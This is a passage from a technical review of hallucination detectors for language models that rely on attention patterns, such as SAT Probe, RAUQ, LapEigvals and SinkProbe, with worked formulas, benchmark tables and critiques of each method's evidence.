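1. In the early layers, the feed-forward networks add facts about the subject to the hidden state of its last token. After "Iron Man", for example, GPT-2's hidden state favours words such as "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor".
2. The last token of the prompt gathers the relation, here "is owned by".
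3. In later layers, heads at the last token attend to the subject and extract the attribute that fits the relation.

Blocking the last token's attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. In 68.2% of GPT-2's prompts, the combined attention output of at least one layer already pointed to the final answer. That share dropped to 30.2% when the last token could not attend to the subject.

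If a model has learned little about a subject, its early layers have little information to add at the subject's last token. An attention head that extracts the subject's owner may then match that token poorly and put more weight on other tokens, so weak attention to the subject might indicate that the model retrieved little. Geva and colleagues did not show this, because they studied only correct answers.

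The mechanism also matters much less when the prompt supplies the answer. In *From RAGs to rich parameters*, Wadhwa, Seetharaman and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-2-7B and Phi-2 short generated passages that contained the answer. Blocking attention to the subject in the question then lowered the answer's probability by less than 5%, while blocking attention to the answer word in the passage lowered it by 20% to 25%.

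### SAT Probe

Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Satisfies*, turned this idea into a detector called SAT Probe. They treat a factual question as a list of constraints, and an answer is wrong if it breaks any of them. A request for a book by Ernest Hemingway published between 1923 and 1939 has two constraints, the author and the dates. A question about Michael Jordan's year of birth has one, and its constraint tokens are his name.

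Let $T$ be the last token before the answer and $C$ the tokens of one constraint. SAT Probe's main feature for each head is the largest weight that $T$ puts on any token in $C$:

$$A_C = \max_{c \in C} a_{Tc}$$

It takes the maximum because the informative token varies. In "Kelly Oubre Jr.", for example, most of the attention goes to "Oubre" and very little to "Jr.". A second version uses the size of the vector that the head moves from the constraint to $T$:

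$$B_C = \max_{c \in C} \lVert a_{Tc} W_O v_c \rVert = \max_{c \in C} a_{Tc} \lVert W_O v_c \rVert$$

$B_C$ includes the value vector $v_c$, so it doesn't measure attention alone, and only $A_C$ is an attention-pattern probe. A large attention weight on a token with a tiny value vector gives a large $A_C$ but a small $B_C$.

Logistic regression then estimates whether the answer satisfies the constraint, using one number per head, which gives 1,024 numbers for Llama-2-7B and 5,120 for the 70B model. For questions with several constraints, SAT Probe multiplies the estimates.

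The experiments covered ten datasets with over 40,000 prompts, and three sizes of Llama 2. They count any incorrect answer as an error, which is the broad sense of confabulation. The baseline is the model's confidence, meaning the probability it gives to its own answer. Averaging the AUROCs over the three models gives:

| Question about | Confidence | Attention weights | Contribution norms | Confidence and attention |
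|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball player's birth year | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Football team's founding year | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Film's director | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Song's performer | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Person's citizenship | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Organization's headquarters | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Person's mother tongue | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
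| Book by author and date | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Nobel winner by birthplace | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Word by first and last letter | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.73 |

Attention weights predict errors better than confidence on four datasets and worse on six, so the two are roughly comparable. Combining them usually helps, which suggests that they miss different errors. But the comparison favours attention, because SAT Probe learns from labelled answers to the same type of question, while confidence needs no labels. On the mother-tongue questions, for instance, a trained probe could learn which kinds of names the model tends to get wrong. Yuksekgonul and colleagues did not train a hidden-state probe, so their results do not show whether adding attention improves on hidden states alone.

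They report that raw weights work better than contribution norms, but this is true only for the three datasets with two constraints. On the other seven, the norms are slightly ahead, at 0.82 compared with 0.81.

Attention weights probably predict mistakes partly because they reflect how famous the subject is. They predicted how well known a basketball player was, measured by the number of links on the player's WikiData page, with a rank correlation of at least 0.65 in every model, and models make fewer mistakes about famous people. But the link count scored 0.03 to 0.15 lower than attention weights on the four datasets that had it, so fame doesn't seem to explain the whole signal.

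SAT Probe can predict an error before the model has finished computing its next token. For the 7B and 13B models, Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that the probe lost little accuracy when it used only the earlier layers, and stopping there would save about half the running time on failed questions for most datasets. For the 70B model, the probe lost some accuracy. Hidden states are available just as early and often work best in the middle layers, so early prediction isn't an advantage of SAT Probe over hidden-state probes.

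For the 7B model, a single probe trained on all seven one-constraint datasets was nearly as good as separate probes, with an average of 0.80 compared with 0.82. For the 70B model, the average was 0.74 with the single probe and 0.80 with separate probes. SAT Probe also requires the constraint tokens to be identified, as they were in the experiments.

### Blocking attention to the question

A hidden-state probe may already use information that attention carries from the question. In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this with 12 models on four question-answering datasets. They trained probes to detect wrong answers, then blocked all later tokens from attending to the key words of the question. The probe's prediction flipped for some answers, which they call question-anchored, and stayed the same for the rest, which they call answer-anchored. Predictions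 for answer-anchored cases also changed little when the model processed the answer without any question.

Question-anchored answers were more often correct and tended to be about well-known subjects, while answer-anchored answers were more often about obscure ones. This fits the idea behind SAT Probe. If the model retrieves little about an obscure subject, blocking the retrieval should have little effect. In that case, the attention weights could show the failed retrieval directly, while the hidden-state probe has to rely on the answer's wording.

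A less interesting possibility is that blocking the question mostly pushes the probe towards the verdict "wrong". Answers it had already classified as wrong could not then flip, so the question-anchored group would consist mainly of correct answers about familiar subjects. Luo and colleagues partly address this with a second experiment, in which they used only correct answers and replaced the subject of the question with another one. The question-anchored answers still flipped more often.

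They also used the distinction to improve detection. One method predicts which group an answer belongs to and combines two specialized probes accordingly. Another rescales the attention from the answer to the question before the probe reads the hidden state. Averaged over four datasets and two models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, the ordinary probe had an AUROC of 0.806, the specialized probes 0.839 and the rescaling 0.862. The specialized probes thus achieved more than half of the rescaling method's gain without changing attention. The rescaling method still uses a hidden-state probe, so its result shows that attention to the question affects how useful the hidden states are, not that the attention weights contain extra information.

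### Attention to the preceding token

Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads*, look instead at attention to the preceding token. When they asked Llama-3.1-8B what Henry VIII is holding in a portrait, it wrote "falcon" instead of gloves and a dagger. One head in layer 29 attended strongly to the preceding token through most of the answer, but much less at "falcon". The researchers suggest that a model making an error relies more on general expectations and less on the immediate context.

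Their detector, RAUQ, needs no labelled answers. In each layer $\ell$, it picks the head with the highest average attention to the preceding token over an answer of $N$ tokens:

$$h_\ell = \arg\max_h \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=2}^{N} a^{\ell,h}_{i,i-1}$$

On TruthfulQA, this head showed a clear difference between correct and incorrect answers, but averaging over all heads in the layer largely hid it. For example, suppose the selected head's weight falls from 0.60 to 0.30 on a wrong answer while 31 other heads stay around 0.05. The layer's average then falls only from 0.067 to 0.058, a difference that small random changes in the other heads can easily hide.

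The selection rule picks heads that usually attend to the preceding token, without using answer correctness. It selects many of the same heads for translation and question answering. The name "uncertainty-aware" may therefore be misleading, since the usual function of these heads could simply be to link neighbouring tokens.

RAUQ combines the selected weight with the probability $p_i$ that the model gave to each token. It computes a confidence $c_i$ for each token in turn:

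$$c_1 = p_1, \qquad c_i = \alpha p_i + (1-\alpha)\, a_{i,i-1}\, c_{i-1}$$

The last term lowers a token's confidence when the token depends on a low-confidence predecessor. The constant $\alpha$ is 0.2 for base models. For each layer, the uncertainty of the answer is the average of $-\log c_i$ over its tokens, and RAUQ takes the highest value among the middle third of the layers.

If both tokens in a two-token answer have a probability of 0.9 and the attention weight is 0.6, the second token's confidence is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.61, and the uncertainty is 0.30. With the same token probabilities but a weight of 0.2, the confidence falls to 0.32 and the uncertainty rises to 0.62.

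The main experiments use the prediction rejection ratio. It measures how much the quality of the remaining answers improves as the detector rejects up to half of them, with 0 for random rejection and 1 for perfect rejection. These are averages over four base models with 7 to 10 billion parameters, for all twelve datasets and for two closed-book ones:

| Score | All datasets | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
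|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.323 | 0.615 | 0.073 |
| Average log-probability per token | 0.353 | 0.607 | 0.246 |
| RAUQ | 0.380 | 0.609 | 0.178 |

RAUQ is the best of the three overall, but not on either closed-book dataset. Much of its advantage comes from translation. When Vazhentsev and colleagues removed the attention weight from the recurrence, the average score for Llama-3.1-8B over all datasets fell from 0.413 to 0.330, but the TriviaQA score only fell from 0.522 to 0.514. Short answers may be one reason for the smaller drop, because RAUQ's score for a single-token answer depends only on $p_1$ and doesn't use attention.

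For instruction-tuned models, $\alpha$ is 0.9, which leaves attention a small role. Even for base models, attention may not be essential. When the researchers replaced the attention weights with a gradient-based measure of influence, the average over seven datasets fell from 0.444 to 0.440.

### Errors from memory and errors about a text

RAUQ might still detect some kinds of error better than others. In *The Map of Misbelief*, Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025) distinguish extrinsic from intrinsic hallucinations. Extrinsic hallucinations are claims without support in the training data, which they tested using closed-book questions based on Wikipedia and questions about invented entities. Intrinsic hallucinations contradict or go beyond the prompt, and are close to contextual hallucinations. They tested these using passages that lack the answer, contradict themselves or conflict with common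 knowledge.

One study compared RAUQ with variants that average attention over all input tokens, or over all earlier tokens, on six instruction-tuned models. Farquhar and colleagues' semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings vary, worked best on extrinsic errors. The averaging variants worked best on intrinsic ones. This seems plausible, because a model that lacks a fact may guess differently each time, while a misleading passage can produce the same wrong answer every time.

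However, the second result may have little to do with attention. A head's weights sum to one, so its average weight on $m$ input tokens is at most $1/m$, or 0.005 for a prompt of 200 tokens. The attention term in the recurrence then almost vanishes unless the next token is very improbable, and $c_i \approx \alpha p_i$ for every token after the first. If the first token starts at $c_1 = p_1$, as in the original method, the uncertainty becomes

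$$u \approx -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i + \frac{N-1}{N}\log\frac{1}{\alpha}$$

The first term is the ordinary average log-probability with its sign reversed. The second depends only on the answer's length. With $\alpha = 0.2$, it is 0 for one token, 0.80 for two and 1.53 for twenty, so longer answers look less certain.

This could explain the results for Qwen-2.5-7B on passages that contradict themselves. Log-probability alone had an AUROC of 0.504, while averaging over the input and averaging over all earlier tokens each gave 0.722. Hajji and colleagues attribute the two variants' similarity to low attention weights. They did not include a baseline using answer length, which would have shown how much of the improvement answer length explains.

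They also found that in five of the six models, averaging over heads worked slightly better than selecting a single head, contrary to the original RAUQ result. But these overall scores pool all datasets, so a detector can do well by telling one dataset from another. They also chose $\alpha$ using most of the benchmarks they report results on. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that attention detects errors about a text better than errors from memory, although the earlier results on contextual hallucinations support the same conclusion.

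### A famous subject with a false association

Weak attention to the subject might indicate that the model knows little about it, but the model also makes some errors about subjects it knows well. Gemma-2-9B answered Mozart when asked who composed the tune of "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star". The tune is a French folk song, but Mozart wrote well-known variations on it, so his name often appears with the song's title.

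If the model follows the three steps above, the early layers add many associations at the song's title, probably including Mozart. The last token then attends strongly to the title and retrieves one of these associations. SAT Probe would detect strong attention to a famous subject, which it has learned to associate with correct answers. The contribution norm wouldn't help either, because it measures the size of the retrieved vector, not which composer the vector makes more likely.

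*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes heads that could cause such errors. These "subject heads" attend strongly to the subject and extract facts about it. They often extract the correct fact, but they also extract irrelevant ones when the question asks for a different kind of fact. Cheang and colleagues likewise describe hallucinations that involve the same recall process as correct answers. A high attention weight can therefore indicate that the model retrieved a fact, but not that it retrieved the right one.

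Attention might do better in cases like SAT Probe's citizenship questions, where the model's confidence was almost useless, at 0.56, while attention weights reached 0.74. Perhaps the model often gave a country with high confidence based on the person's name, and weak attention was a sign that it had learned little about the person. Such an error would also be a false association, but with an obscure subject.

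RAUQ sometimes detects false associations about famous subjects, as when attention to the preceding token fell at "Mozart", but it doesn't do so reliably. Vazhentsev and colleagues inspected the 20 TruthfulQA answers from Llama-3.1-8B that RAUQ scored as most uncertain and the 20 it scored as least uncertain. In the first group 95% were wrong, but so were 50% in the second, and most of those errors were common misconceptions. The sample is small, and TruthfulQA's questions were chosen because they invite such misconceptions.

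A better test would compare correct and incorrect answers about the same famous subjects, so that a probe could not succeed by detecting that a subject is famous. Neither the SAT Probe nor the RAUQ experiments include this comparison.

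## The shape of the whole attention map

Lookback Lens needs the position where the supplied text ends, and SAT Probe needs the positions of the words that name the subject. A detector needs neither if it ignores what the tokens are and measures only how each head distributes its attention. It can then treat closed-book questions and questions with a passage in the same way.

Sriramanan and colleagues published LLM-Check, an early detector of this kind, in 2024. Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues (2025) followed with LapEigvals, in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps*. A partly overlapping group then introduced SinkProbe in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*. The three detectors start from determinants, graph theory and attention sinks respectively, but they use closely related numbers.

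### Reading a triangular matrix

A head's attention map is the matrix of all its attention weights on a text. Row $i$ is the attention pattern at token $i$, and column $j$ holds the weights that tokens put on token $j$. Tokens can't attend to later tokens, so the matrix is lower triangular, with zeros above the diagonal. The diagonal entry $a_{ii}$ is the weight that token $i$ puts on itself, called its self-attention.

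LLM-Check uses the logarithm of the map's determinant. For a lower triangular matrix, the determinant is the product of the diagonal entries. To see this, expand it along the first row, where only $a_{11}$ is nonzero. This leaves $a_{11}$ times the determinant of a smaller triangular matrix, and the same step works again until no rows are left. Taking the logarithm and dividing by the number of tokens $T$ gives

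$$\frac{1}{T}\log\det A = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\log a_{ii}$$

which is the average log self-attention. LLM-Check averages this over the heads of a layer and needs no labelled answers. Sriramanan and colleagues found lower values for hallucinated text.

LapEigvals treats the tokens as nodes in a graph and the attention weights as its edges. It computes the Laplacian $L = D - A$, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix of the average attention each token receives. Token $i$ is visible to itself and every later token, $T - i + 1$ tokens in all, so

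$$d_{ii} = \frac{1}{T-i+1}\sum_{u=i}^{T} a_{ui}$$

An eigenvalue of $L$ is a number $\lambda$ for which $\det(L - \lambda I) = 0$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Since $L - \lambda I$ is also lower triangular, its determinant is again a product of diagonal entries:

$$\det(L - \lambda I) = \prod_{i=1}^{T}\left(d_{ii} - a_{ii} - \lambda\right)$$

The product is zero exactly when $\lambda$ equals one of the differences $d_{ii} - a_{ii}$, so these are the eigenvalues.

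SinkProbe uses the sink score $s_i$, a standard measure of how strongly a token attracts attention. It is the same average as $d_{ii}$. (The paper prints the divisor as $T - i$, which works only if the numbering starts at zero.) Each Laplacian eigenvalue is therefore a token's sink score minus its self-attention:

$$\lambda_i = s_i - a_{ii}$$

Here are all three measures for two maps of three tokens:

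| | Strong sink | Weak sink |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Row 2 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Row 3 | 0.7, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 |
| Sink scores | 0.833, 0.15, 0.2 | 0.567, 0.4, 0.5 |
| Laplacian eigenvalues | −0.167, −0.05, 0 | −0.433, −0.1, 0 |
| Average log self-attention | −1.073 | −0.462 |

In the first map, the first column adds up to 2.5 and three tokens can attend to the first token, so its sink score is 2.5/3 = 0.833. The first token can attend only to itself, so its self-attention is 1 and the eigenvalue is 0.833 − 1 = −0.167.

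The last token can receive attention only from itself, so its eigenvalue is always zero and its sink score is just its self-attention. In the second map that score is 0.5, the second highest, although no other token attends to it. Other tokens near the end of a text have a milder form of this problem because their averages cover only a few rows.

### What the eigenvalues leave out

Binkowski and colleagues chose the Laplacian because its eigenvalues can reveal disruptions in how information flows through a graph. This works for graphs whose edges have no direction. There, the second-smallest eigenvalue, the Fiedler value, is close to zero when the graph almost falls apart into two pieces. The eigenvalues of a triangular Laplacian don't have this property. Write $n_i = T - i + 1$ for the number of tokens that can attend to token $i$, and $m_i$ for the average weight it receives from later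 tokens only. Then

$$s_i = \frac{a_{ii} + (n_i - 1)\,m_i}{n_i}, \qquad \lambda_i = \frac{n_i - 1}{n_i}\,(m_i - a_{ii})$$

The fraction is close to 1 except for the last few tokens. An eigenvalue is therefore roughly the attention a token gets from later tokens minus the attention it gives itself, regardless of which later tokens attend to it. If the third token moves 0.1 of its attention from the first token to the second, and the fourth token moves 0.1 the other way, no eigenvalue changes.

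The formula also implies that LapEigvals ranks later sinks above the first token, because it keeps the largest eigenvalues of each head. The first token's self-attention is always 1, so its eigenvalue can't be positive. A later token has a positive eigenvalue if the tokens after it attend to it more than it attends to itself.

To measure connectivity, a researcher can make the graph undirected by averaging each weight with its mirror image across the diagonal. The Fiedler value is then 0.47 for the example map with the strong sink and 0.37 for the other. The map with the strong sink is harder to split because both other tokens connect strongly to the first one. *Does the Optimal Hallucination Detector for Agentic Tool Calls Depend on Model* describes a detector by Noël that monitors the Fiedler value to catch faulty tool calls.

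*CHORD* (2026) also makes the map symmetric when it adapts LapEigvals as a baseline for detection across models, so the diagonal shortcut no longer applies. It uses the smallest eigenvalues instead of the largest. The "LapEigvals" results in *CHORD* are therefore based on a different feature from the original.

### LapEigvals against the log-determinant

LapEigvals sorts each head's eigenvalues, keeps up to 100 of the largest, and trains a logistic regression on those from all heads and layers. For Llama-3.1-8B, that can mean 102,400 numbers per answer. GPT-4o-mini labelled the answers by comparing them with reference answers, so the detector predicts any factual error, which is the broad sense of confabulation. On TriviaQA, the AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B were:

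| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| LLM-Check's score, without training | 0.532 |
| Logistic regression on log-determinants | 0.842 |
| Logistic regression on Laplacian eigenvalues | 0.889 |

The first two methods start from the same self-attention weights, so the gap of 0.31 comes from learning how to combine the heads. If self-attention rises on wrong answers in some heads and falls in others, a plain average cancels much of the signal. The untrained score also seems to depend heavily on the set-up, since it was 0.678 in the SinkProbe experiments on the same model and dataset.

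The eigenvalues beat the trained log-determinants by a fairly stable margin. Across four prompts, the eigenvalues scored between 0.882 and 0.895, and the log-determinants between 0.842 and 0.860. But a log-determinant is one number per head, while LapEigvals can use 100, so some of the lead may come from the extra detail and not from the Laplacian.

Binkowski and colleagues also tested heads one at a time. On TriviaQA, the eigenvalues differed significantly between right and wrong answers in 91% of Llama-3.1-8B's heads, compared with 80% for the log-determinant. This test favours the eigenvalues because it counts each head's ten largest eigenvalues as ten separate examples, although eigenvalues from the same answer are not independent. Having ten times as many data points makes small differences look significant.

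LapEigvals performed better with eigenvalues from all layers than from the best single layer, scoring 0.872 versus 0.780 on TriviaQA when the model sampled its answers at a low temperature. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, hidden-state probes gained almost nothing from extra layers. The difference may arise because the residual stream already accumulates the output of earlier layers, while an attention map describes only its own layer.

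The method also needs at least as many tokens as eigenvalues. Answers to trivia questions are short, so the map has to include the prompt. The main prompt in these experiments was long and included worked examples. Because tokens can't attend to later ones, the attention weights within that fixed text are the same for every question, and only the rows for the question and the answer can change the eigenvalues.

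### Sink scores and their rivals

SinkProbe omits the subtraction of self-attention and trains a logistic regression on the highest sink scores of each head, ten in the main analysis. The experiments covered seven datasets and four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. A language model again judged whether each answer was correct.

Sink scores had the highest AUROC in 23 of the 28 combinations of model and dataset. Their lead over the next best method was usually about 1%, as with Llama-3.2-3B on TriviaQA, where they scored 0.835 and the runner-up 0.827. In the five losses, they fell behind by between 0.2% and 6.4%. Averaging the four models gives these scores on four of the datasets:

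| Features | NQ-Open | TruthfulQA | SQuADv2 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Check's score, without training | 0.683 | 0.686 | 0.653 | 0.737 |
| Log-determinants | 0.758 | 0.777 | 0.750 | 0.803 |
| Laplacian eigenvalues | 0.777 | 0.767 | 0.771 | 0.808 |
| Lookback ratios | 0.779 | 0.771 | 0.773 | 0.834 |
| TOHA's distances | 0.780 | 0.785 | 0.775 | 0.819 |
| Sink scores | 0.789 | 0.786 | 0.780 | 0.834 |

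The five trained methods score within about 0.03 of one another on every dataset, and each method's score on TruthfulQA typically varies by about 0.05 between test folds. The consistent wins for sink scores suggest a real but small advantage.

The results for lookback ratios and TOHA are more surprising. Both methods measure how strongly an answer depends on a supplied text, yet they do about as well on NQ-Open's closed-book questions, where the prompt contains only the instructions and the question, as on SQuADv2, which comes with passages. One possible explanation is that they partly measure attention to the first token, which is part of the prompt and usually the strongest sink. A head that puts 90% of its weight there has a high lookback ratio even if it uses nothing from the rest of the prompt.

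*Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* treats sinks as the common basis of all these methods. The connection is an exact identity for LapEigvals but much looser for the log-determinant. The paper's argument is that when later tokens attend to a sink, less weight remains on the diagonal and the log-determinant score falls, as it does in the example maps. But the score falls further when there is no sink and every token spreads its weight evenly. On a text of 100 tokens, evenly spread attention gives an average log self-attention of −3.64. If every token after the first instead gives 0.8 of its weight to the first token and 0.2 to itself, the average is −1.59. A low score can mean either a strong sink or very diffuse attention.

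### Which sinks carry the signal

To find out which sink scores matter, the SinkProbe researchers retrained the classifier with an L1 penalty, which pushes most weights to exactly zero. The classifier kept 1% to 4% of the features, and its accuracy was comparable to before. For Llama-3.2-3B, it kept 58 of 6,720 features on TruthfulQA and 204 on NQ-Open. The researchers take this as a sign that the signal is fairly localized in the model. However, when features are correlated, an L1 penalty tends to keep one and drop the others, even if the others would have worked nearly as well. A second measure of importance spread it over more features.

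Using five sink scores per head instead of two noticeably improved detection. The top-ranked sink is almost always in the prompt and is typically the first token, but from the third rank onwards, sinks are increasingly likely to be in the answer. The paper concludes that these later sinks are crucial for detection. Some of them may not be sinks in the usual sense, because a token near the end of an answer can get a high score by attending to itself, as the three-token examples show.

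Sink scores are most likely to add information that hidden states lack if they come from sinks with small value vectors, because the attention weight on those sinks barely changes the head's output. But the SinkProbe researchers conclude that their classifier relies mainly on sinks with large value vectors. These sinks strongly affect the head's output and therefore the hidden state, so a hidden-state probe may well detect the same errors.

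The evidence for this conclusion is indirect. On GSM8K and NQ-Open, the researchers compared the size of attention outputs in hallucinated and correct answers from Llama-3.2-3B. The difference peaked in the middle layers, which also had much of the classifier's weight. Some layers did not fit the pattern, and the researchers did not intervene on the sinks to see whether errors changed. The paper also reports that the leading sink alone provides a strong signal. This sink is usually the first token, whose value vector tends to be small, so part of the signal may still be hard to find in hidden states.

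### Concentrated and diffuse attention

Sink scores and eigenvalues summarize the columns of the attention map. van Dijk (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, summarizes the rows. For each token of the answer, the method measures how far a head's attention is from uniform, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

$$D_i = \sum_{j=1}^{i} a_{ij}\log\frac{a_{ij}}{1/i} = \log i - H_i$$

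Here $H_i = -\sum_j a_{ij}\log a_{ij}$ is the entropy of the row. The divergence is 0 for uniform attention and reaches its maximum, $\log i$, when all the weight is on one token. In the example maps, the third row has a divergence of 0.30 with the strong sink and 0.07 with the weak one. The order of the weights doesn't affect the divergence, so a row of 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 would also give 0.30. The divergence therefore can't distinguish a head that focuses on the first token from one that focuses on the name in the question.

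The detector averages the divergence over the answer, which gives one number per head, and trains a logistic regression with an L1 penalty to predict whether the answer is correct. These are its AUROCs:

| Dataset | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 0.906 | 0.906 | 0.891 |
| TriviaQA | 0.835 | 0.846 | 0.835 |
| HotpotQA | 0.804 | 0.796 | 0.778 |
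| GSM8K | 0.767 | 0.945 | 0.789 |

The TruthfulQA scores come from only 216 samples. They are also based on choices between given answers, so they don't measure how well the method detects errors in answers that a model writes itself.

Van Dijk expects attention to be diffuse when the model doesn't know which token matters, but highly concentrated when it is confident and wrong, so almost any result would fit this explanation. The classifier can learn a different direction for each head, so its success doesn't show which account is right. This flexibility may still be useful, because *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* averages entropy over the heads of a layer, which would hide opposite changes in different heads.

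Length is a concern because the maximum divergence grows with the number of tokens. For Llama-3.2-3B on TriviaQA, van Dijk found that none of the simple properties tested, including prompt length and answer length, predicted correctness much better than chance on its own. The checks did not cover GSM8K, a set of math problems, where a long solution could be a sign that the model is struggling.

Removing the most heavily weighted heads had surprisingly little effect. Again with Llama-3.2-3B on TriviaQA, the detector scored 0.858 with all its heads, 0.853 without the top ten and 0.872 without the top 50. Many heads therefore seem to carry the same information. Divergence and sink scores are different features, but this result is a reason to doubt that a sparse classifier has found a localized signal. Replacing the average over the answer with the maximum lowered the score to 0.795, so isolated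 spikes of attention don't explain the detector's performance.

### Outgoingness

Jalilifard, Rocha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs*, look for bottlenecks, places where information from many tokens has to pass through one. They begin with Forman-Ricci curvature, a measure from graph theory that is low for edges with few alternative routes around them. It is expensive to compute on long texts, so their detector uses cheaper substitutes. One is the "outgoingness" of a pair of tokens:

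$$\mathrm{Outgoingness}(u, v) = d(u) + d(v)$$

where $d(u)$ is the total weight that token $u$ puts on its neighbours. They describe it as a measure of how broadly a token distributes its attention. But a token's weights add up to one, so if its neighbours are the other tokens, then $d(u) = 1 - a_{uu}$ and

$$\mathrm{Outgoingness}(u, v) = 2 - a_{uu} - a_{vv}$$

For the second and third tokens of the example maps, this gives 1.6 with the strong sink and 1.0 with the weak one. Like LLM-Check's score, outgoingness thus depends only on self-attention, so it is the same for a token that puts 0.8 of its weight on a single sink and one that spreads 0.8 over fifty tokens. The detector's other feature, the entropy of the whole map, can distinguish these cases.

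For each head, the detector uses the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of outgoingness together with the entropy. Jalilifard and colleagues tested it on TruthfulQA and NQ-Open with four models and two sampling temperatures. They labelled answers with GPT-4 and counted an answer as hallucinated if any part of it was wrong or made up. The detector's AUROC averaged 0.804 over the 16 combinations, compared with 0.775 for LapEigvals. It scored higher in 15 of the 16, which suggests that LapEigvals' many eigenvalues are unnecessary.

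How attention differs on hallucinated answers depends on the model. In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, hallucinated answers had more diffuse attention and mostly lower self-attention. In Phi-4 and Qwen3-32B, most heads had higher self-attention on hallucinated answers, with little visible change in entropy. A fixed rule that treats low self-attention as a sign of hallucination, as LLM-Check's does, would therefore be wrong for many heads in Phi-4 and Qwen3-32B.

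Jalilifard and colleagues describe both patterns as impaired sharing of context. Because that label covers opposite changes, it can't be used to predict what a new model will do. They also acknowledge that their features can't distinguish a real bottleneck from a gap in the model's knowledge or an ordinary attention sink.

### The missing hidden-state baseline

SinkProbe's main results compare sink scores only with other attention features, so its 23 wins don't show whether sink scores outperform hidden states. Jalilifard and colleagues include one method based on hidden states, EigenScore, which samples several answers and measures how much their hidden states vary. EigenScore averaged 0.773 in their tests, but it is not a probe trained on labelled answers.

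The abstract of the published LapEigvals paper likewise claims the best performance only "among attention-based methods". Van Dijk, however, quotes results from Binkowski and colleagues that include a hidden-state probe. These are the AUROCs for Llama-3.2-3B:

| Input | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | 0.850 | 0.823 |
| Laplacian eigenvalues | 0.836 | 0.829 |

The hidden-state probe scores 0.014 higher on TriviaQA and 0.006 lower on TruthfulQA, which is close to a tie. Van Dijk's own scores of 0.835 and 0.906 aren't directly comparable with these results because they come from different answers and, for TruthfulQA, a different task.

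A probe on eigenvalues can roughly match a hidden-state probe on closed-book questions, at least for one small model. Van Dijk gives no result for the two inputs combined.

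## Both signals compared and combined on the same answers

Neither the near-tie between eigenvalues and hidden states on Llama-3.2-3B nor the comparison in Lookback Lens shows whether a probe with both inputs would beat a probe with either one alone. A few studies measure both signals on the same items, and some also combine them. None trains and tunes the two kinds of probe equally and then adds attention weights to a strong hidden-state probe, so their results depend heavily on the set-up.

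### A trained probe against a single number

*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* covers three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, compressed to 4-bit weights to run on a consumer graphics card. Each model read 400 items from each of four datasets. TruthfulQA, HaluEval-QA and a synthetic set pair a true and a false answer to the same prompt, while FEVER contains claims that Wikipedia supports or refutes. The datasets supply all the answers, so the results concern recognizing false statements, not detecting the models' own confabulations.

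The hidden-state probe is a logistic regression on the last answer token. The attention signal is the entropy of that token's attention pattern, averaged over the heads of a layer. The study computed it in the first, middle and last layers and reported the best of the three. These are the ranges of AUROC over the three models:

| Dataset | Linear probe | Attention entropy |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.904–0.915 | 0.489–0.603 |
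| FEVER | 0.921–0.960 | 0.580–0.686 |
| Synthetic facts | 0.998–1.000 | 0.639–0.774 |
| HaluEval-QA | 0.997–0.998 | 0.866–0.941 |

The setup favours the hidden-state probe, which learned a weight for each of 3,584 or 4,096 numbers from 280 labelled items and could use the best of about 30 layers. The attention score was a single number from one of three layers, with no training. Averaging over heads may also have obscured part of the attention signal, as it probably did for LLM-Check's untrained score.

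Training an attention-based detector can make it more accurate, as *Reading Between the Lines* (Yao, Kulshrestha and colleagues, 2025) showed with models that answer questions about text in pictures. One detector adds up the attention to the image in the middle layers and applies a threshold. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it chose correctly between answering and abstaining in 57% of cases. A small neural network trained on each head's average attention to the image chose correctly in 72%.

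Sampling error is also fairly large in the quantized-model study, because each probe's test set has only 80 items. For $n_1$ wrong and $n_0$ right answers, a standard approximation to the standard error of an AUROC $A$ is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n_1-1)(Q_1 - A^2) + (n_0-1)(Q_2 - A^2)}{n_1 n_0}}, \qquad Q_1 = \frac{A}{2-A}, \quad Q_2 = \frac{2A^2}{1+A}$$

With $A = 0.9$ and 40 answers of each kind, $Q_1$ is 0.818, $Q_2$ is 0.853 and the standard error is 0.036. A measured score of 0.90 is compatible with a true value from about 0.83 to 0.97. Sampling error of this size can't explain a gap of 0.3 on TruthfulQA, but it makes small differences between models or layers meaningless. The study also seems to have picked each probe's best layer by its test score, which raises the reported peak somewhat.

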